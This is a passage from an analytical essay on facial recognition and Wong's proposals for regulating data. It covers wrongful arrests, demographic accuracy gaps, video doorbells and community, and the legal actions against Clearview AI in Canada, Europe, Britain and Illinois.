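CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June. Dillon, the man in its headline, had told police he was more than 300 miles from the crime. In another case, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

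In most of these cases, a basic check would have exposed the mistake. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, but he had not been at the bank. He says in his complaint that the department's own policy already treated a face match as a lead, not proof of identity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, holding that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing.

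So the arrests are at least as much evidence of careless policing as of biased software. A dozen cases also cannot establish a racial disparity unless we know how many searches police ran on each group. Still, if officers fail to check matches, the people the software most often misidentifies will be wrongly arrested most often.

The industry replies that the gaps are large as ratios but small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example where the false match rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, but still only 0.1 per cent. The association adds that the worst algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to reach the market. Accuracy has also improved. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and found that algorithms in 2026 could match a photograph of him in full profile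 to it. Algorithms from about 2023 succeeded only when his face was turned no more than 60 degrees.

In the simple model above, a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, which is small for unlocking a phone, would produce 10,000 false matches among 10 million faces. An operator could raise the threshold to avoid this, but if everyone faces the same threshold, some groups may still have many more false matches than others. Grother's success in finding the right person does not rule out this disparity, since his slides also report large gaps in false matches between groups.

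Even if developers closed the accuracy gaps, equality would still depend on where organisations put the cameras and whom they search for. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the customers its staff confronted were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. According to Reason, Hill reports that China has a "red list" of important people whom facial recognition systems do not recognise. Perfect accuracy would make that arrangement more unequal, because the system would track everybody else without fail.

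Better accuracy also strengthens Wong's argument from autonomy. Belgrade's cameras would threaten free movement more if they never made a mistake. Selinger and Leong (2021), in *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, treat the harms of perfect facial surveillance separately from harms that fall unevenly on different groups. Buolamwini told The Markup in *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) that armed robots that can carry facial recognition would be extremely dangerous even without any bias. Wong's objection would still apply if somebody fixed the bias, unlike objections based only on bias.

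### Community

In her preview of the chapter on faces, Wong mentions only "potential concerns" for community. The book's fullest illustration of these concerns comes earlier, in the story of the Madeups, whose video doorbell records faces but does not necessarily recognise them.

The Madeups, the invented family, buy a Ring doorbell after their fifteen-year-old twins urge them to, and they like being able to greet couriers and see the children come home. After neighbours complain of stolen parcels, the family widens the area the camera covers and shares footage on Ring's neighbourhood-watch app. Then Claire counts fifty video doorbells on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store. The doorbells mostly record children, customers of the local bars and shops, and people who have to walk or take the bus to work. Wong writes that the feel of the street "suddenly turns oppressive".

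Each household had a decent reason for buying a doorbell, but none chose to create a record of everyone who uses the street. Wong uses the story to show how private choices can have collective effects. Ring, the real company, has added to those effects by forming partnerships with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies. Police could once use a portal to ask owners directly for footage without a warrant. After criticism, in 2021 Ring began requiring police to make these requests publicly in its app, though they can still get a warrant if an owner refuses.

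Jason answers that the family is doing nothing wrong, and that reporting parcel thieves and trespassers matters more than whether people are seen going about their day. He has a point, and people on a street have always noticed who comes and goes. But a neighbour at a window can be seen from the pavement, forgets most of what she sees and cannot give the police a recording of last month, whereas Ring subscribers can download footage and keep it indefinitely. A story about an invented family cannot show whether this makes real streets less friendly, and even in the story Jason's blog readers disagree about it.

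Recognition poses a more definite threat to community because it can reveal who knows whom. Wong's 2021 essay mentions a harmless version, Apple software that tells people which of their friends is at the door. Co-appearance analysis goes much further. It searches video for everyone who has been in contact with a particular person and, according to Reason, can identify friends, political allies and members of the same religion. A meeting of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so recognising 100 faces at one meeting gives 4,950 possible connections to examine. Someone might then stay away to protect her friends, even if she did not fear for herself. That harm is hard to describe as a loss to one person's autonomy, which is a reason to treat community as a separate value.

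The Madeup twins disagree about what their family should do. Corey wants to switch off the recording and suggests that Claire, a respected teacher, could persuade the neighbours to do the same. Wong thinks norms spread in roughly this way, with advocates winning support in a few places first. Jack replies that every other owner would have to switch off too. He is right that the number of owners matters, because if only the Madeups do it, people walking to the bus will still pass dozens of cameras.

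## What Wong would regulate, and what regulators have done

A government can set rules for everyone who collects data, while one family that switches off its video doorbell changes little. Wong called for such rules in an essay for The Conversation in May 2024, soon after Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced $2.4 billion for artificial intelligence, including money for an AI Safety Institute. Wong argued that governments were focusing on how people use AI and neglecting the data that goes into it.

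### A registry for data about people

The essay divides AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and computers improve faster than governments can regulate them, but governments have long experience collecting and protecting data. Canada and the United States, for instance, let researchers see individual census responses only in certain university data centres. Wong therefore wants governments to start with data. In the 2023 interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Wong went further and said that "if we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms".

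That is about half true for faces. A search needs both an extractor and a database, and without the database it can't identify anyone. But an extractor still works after its developer deletes the photographs used to train it, and police could run it on mugshots they already hold.

Wong's main complaint about existing laws is that banning a system leaves the data in place. A city that outlawed live facial recognition but kept its CCTV recordings, for example, could search them all as soon as a later council repealed the ban. Wong would restrict collection itself, through a national or even global registry. The essay describes it in a few sentences, which amount to this procedure:

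1. A company that wants to collect potentially sensitive data about people applies to the registry and explains why it needs them.
2. If it plans to make the data widely accessible, it also has to justify that and put safeguards in place.
3. The registry approves or refuses the application, and can limit an approval to a certain period or purpose.
4. Regulators look for collection and use that the registry has not authorised, and punish the companies responsible.

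Wong wants the process to be onerous, so that companies ask whether some data are worth the paperwork. She also calls for stronger enforcement of data minimisation, the existing rule that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Where the rules are ambiguous, regulators could refuse on human rights grounds. Wong suggests using dignity and autonomy to decide whether some kinds of data should exist.

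The phrase "potentially sensitive" would make the registry's scope hard to define. *On data's 'practical immortality'*, Poon's review for the British Columbia Review, quotes a passage of the book in which Wong says that "our knee-jerk sense of what personal data are is outdated", because even the way people shake a mouse can help to identify them. If so, a registry that covered all such data would have to examine nearly every business with a website. A narrower registry would need a list of sensitive data, and Wong distrusts such lists. Any such list would include faces, so a registry would work better for them than for data in general.

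European governments have also tried similar measures. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required permits for computerised registers of people, and a 1995 European directive made organisations notify a regulator before processing personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, dropped the general duty to notify. According to its preamble, the duty created paperwork without always improving protection. Wong's registry would be stricter than notification because it could refuse registration, but she does not explain in the essay how it would avoid collecting forms that nobody reads.

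### How the registry would have treated Clearview

Clearview, which the essay does not mention, is a good test of the proposal. In 2017 the company would have had to tell the registry that it planned to copy faces from social media, compute a template for each and keep everything indefinitely. It would also have had to name a purpose, which would have been awkward because its early users included private investors and businesses.

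Suppose Clearview had asked the registry for approval to serve only the police. Data minimisation would have helped less than it seems, because nobody knows in advance whose face the police will need to find, so Clearview could have said that its purpose required everyone's. To refuse, the registry would have had to decide that the purpose did not justify collecting billions of faces, and Wong's appeal to human rights would matter in that decision. The registry might still have allowed something smaller, such as a database of people wanted on arrest warrants, with approval lasting a year.

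More probably, Clearview would never have applied. It worked in secret until a journalist found it, and a registry has no obvious way to notice a company copying public web pages. After it was exposed, though, a regulator would only have had to show that Clearview had no approval, instead of arguing for years about whether photographs on social media count as public. The regulator would still have had to enforce its decision against a company in New York, and a global registry could solve that problem only if the United States joined it.

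The registry also leaves out governments, which are important collectors of data, because Wong designed it for companies. The essay praises governments for their skill with data, but police forces and other agencies are now Clearview's customers. A government that wanted Clearview's searches could approve the company's application.

### The three laws in Wong's essay

Wong named three measures as examples of the focus on how AI is used, and only one of them is in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 acknowledged that data are part of AI systems, but Wong thought it said too little about how much human activity those data record. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed the same month, when Trudeau's government prorogued Parliament before the bill passed. The same bill would also have created a privacy law, much closer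 to what Wong wanted, that let the federal privacy commissioner issue binding orders.

The European Union's AI Act remains in force, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Wong says their list "reads like a list of humanity's worst nightmares" and mentions real-time biometric systems in public spaces, discrimination against vulnerable groups and the prediction of criminality. The Act only partly bans police from using these biometric systems, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

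Wong's essay leaves out Article 5's ban on AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban covers collection, so it applies whether or not anyone ever searches the database, and it describes Clearview's method almost exactly. Wong's criticism is therefore wrong about the part of the Act that matters most for faces.

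Some of the criticism still stands. The Article forbids the scraping system but does not order anyone to delete a database built before 2025. It covers only untargeted scraping for facial recognition databases, and it is doubtful whether it applies to a company in New York that scrapes Europeans' photographs but sells searches only to American police. European regulators have to rely on the GDPR, a data protection law, to order deletion and to act against companies abroad. The EU had not neglected data when Wong wrote, since its regulators had already used the GDPR against Clearview, though the company had resisted them.

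### Canada's orders against Clearview

Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2023 interview discusses the proceedings against Clearview. The Canadian proceedings come closest to Wong's thinking. In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia reported that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions by collecting images of faces without consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate.

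Justice Iyer (2026) sets out the commissioners' reasoning in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. British Columbia exempts information in publications such as magazines, books and newspapers from its consent requirement, and Clearview argued that public websites were publications too. The commissioners replied that social media are different because people keep some control over what they post there. They found that Clearview's purpose was to make money from mass identification, which was unrelated to why people had posted their pictures and put at risk a great many people who would never be involved in a crime.

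This is roughly the question that Wong's registry would ask, except that the commissioners asked it after Clearview had collected three billion images.

The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting Canadians' faces and delete those it had. The company had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, and it rejected the other two recommendations as unjustified and impossible to carry out. As the lawyer Samra notes, the federal commissioner has no power to make orders under the current federal privacy law. The provinces could make orders, and in December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner banned the service there and ordered Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people in the province without consent and to delete those it held.

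By then Clearview had agreed in an Illinois lawsuit to take steps to stop collecting images of state residents' faces and to block searches of the images it already had. It told the commissioner that it could not do the same for British Columbia, but did not say why.

Clearview argued in court that British Columbia had no authority over an American company whose software did not distinguish people by where they lived. Iyer used the same fact against Clearview. The company needs faces from everywhere and says it cannot exclude British Columbia, so access to the province is essential to its business. If the province had no authority, Iyer reasoned, any company that gathered personal information with a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy law. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the order in February 2026.

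The judgment also bears on Wong's claim that the issue is "not about privacy". Iyer writes that control over personal information is "intimately connected" to a person's autonomy, dignity and privacy, and treats the privacy statute as a way to protect all three. A court could thus reach most of Wong's conclusion while still treating the issue as one of privacy.

Alberta's commissioner made a similar order, and Justice Feasby of the province's Court of King's Bench ruled on it in 2025. As Iyer quotes him, the rule of law "would not mean much" if a company could escape an investigation by leaving. He accepted the finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, but held that Alberta's exception for public information violated freedom of expression because it was so narrow that the law also covered ordinary search engines. Wong's registry would face the same objection, since Google collects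 data about people on a far larger scale than most companies that would have to apply.

*Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026) reports that no Quebec court had ruled on the merits by April 2026. That month, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear its British Columbia case, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). So Clearview has obeyed the easiest part of the orders, staying out of a market it had already left, but has fought the parts about collecting and deleting faces.

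### Fines in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned the fine and the order in 2023, ruling that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026.

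The British version of the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court must decide whether Clearview does such monitoring itself. If it does not, the court must decide whether its work is closely enough related to monitoring by its clients, and whether it is exempt because those clients are foreign governments. The campaign group Privacy International told the court that a private company does not acquire a government's exemption by selling to it.

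Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The claim about deletion may well be true, and it supports Wong's case for acting before data is collected. By the time a regulator orders deletion, the company depends on the data to survive and has every reason to fight the order.

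The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 for building an illegal database of faces and failing to tell people it held their data. It threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the company did not stop. Clearview called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, and pointed out that it had no office or customers in the EU. The authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová concludes that Clearview is a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR, and that the results so far are poor.

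### Illinois, where Clearview changed its business

Clearview has given up more in the United States, where it has an office, money and customers. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect face templates, and lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under this law, and Clearview settled in May 2022. It agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law, and to let the state's residents opt out. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, reports that the company now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. It has also extended the opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, as their laws required.

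An opt-out is still a poor substitute for consent. People can opt out only if they know about Clearview, and the company presumably has to keep a template of anyone who opts out to recognise them in new photographs.

Clearview also settled a separate class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose data was in the database. It could not afford a large payment, so it offered the class the cash value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, payable if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview did not promise to change its business.

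The district court accepted an estimate that the stake was worth about $51.75 million. The settlement gave ten shares of that value to each person from Illinois, five to each person from California, New York or Virginia, and one to everyone else. If every US resident had been in the database and had filed a claim, each person from Illinois would have received about 73 cents and each person from Ohio about seven cents before legal fees, by a rough calculation from state populations.

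All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the lawyers replaced them. A bipartisan group of states objected that the settlement needed an injunction or at least a nationwide opt-out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). The consumer group behind the appeal argued that people would in effect have to endorse the activity they were suing over (Public Citizen, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*).

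This settlement is nearly the opposite of Wong's data stakeholdership, because it would have given people a financial interest in the growth of a company that had taken images of their faces, but no say in how it used them.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit court of appeals threw out the settlement's approval, but for the narrower reason that nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. Hamilton saw nothing inherently wrong with the payment or the lack of an injunction, and noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. He wrote that it was up to legislators to weigh the dangers of the technology against its use in solving crimes and clearing innocent people.

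Across these cases, Clearview changed its behaviour where a court could reach its money or its customers. The Illinois law has affected the company more than the GDPR has, though the GDPR is at least as demanding. That is a problem for any new rule about collection, including Wong's.

### Data literacy, a ban and the big companies

Wong's long-term remedy in the book is to widen the human right to education to include data literacy. Wong wants people to understand why a phone does what it does and how many decisions somebody made about data along the way, not merely how to use the phone.

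Poon finds the book's plea for data literacy persuasive but calls widespread literacy "an admittedly lofty goal", given how short people's attention spans have become. The review is otherwise warm. The book won the Balsillie Prize and, according to Wong's website, was a finalist for the 2024 Lionel Gelber Prize.

Even the best-informed person in Canada could not have stopped Clearview from copying a photograph that a friend had posted, so short attention spans are not the main difficulty with facial recognition. But digital literacy can help people notice what a company is doing and complain. The Cadillac Fairview investigation began because a shopper understood what some stray code on a screen might mean. Poon also quotes Wong's criticism that people think about digital literacy too much in terms of individuals and too little in terms of communities, governments and companies. On that view,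 literacy mainly builds support for laws.

Many campaigners want a ban instead. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Ban Facial Recognition from Public Spaces and Borders* announced that the organisation had joined 180 rights groups and experts in calling on governments and companies to stop using facial recognition surveillance in public spaces and at borders. It argues that mass scanning is incompatible with human rights law and that no use of the technology in these places is safe. Human Rights Watch does not trust self-regulation, because at least one company that promised in 2020 to stop selling the technology may have been breaking that promise.

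A ban of this kind has two advantages over a registry. It binds the police as well as companies, and people can often see whether a city has obeyed it, because street cameras are harder to hide than a scraper. Its weakness, which Wong identified, is that it would leave Clearview's database intact. A detective who uploads a single photograph is not scanning a crowd, and so might not be breaking the ban. A government could adopt both proposals, since they cover different parts of the problem.

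More recently, Wong has turned to the largest technology companies. In late 2025 Wong gave talks titled "What Kind of Governor is Big Tech?", and in January 2026 published an opinion piece in the *Globe and Mail* headlined "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives". One reason for the concern, given in the 2023 interview, is that international human rights law applies to states and only very rarely to corporations.

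Iyer notes that Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn all sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop scraping, and that it carried on. These companies write the rules for billions of photographs, but they failed to enforce them against a small start-up. If the platforms were made responsible for preventing scraping, governments would at least be dealing with companies that have offices and money within their reach.
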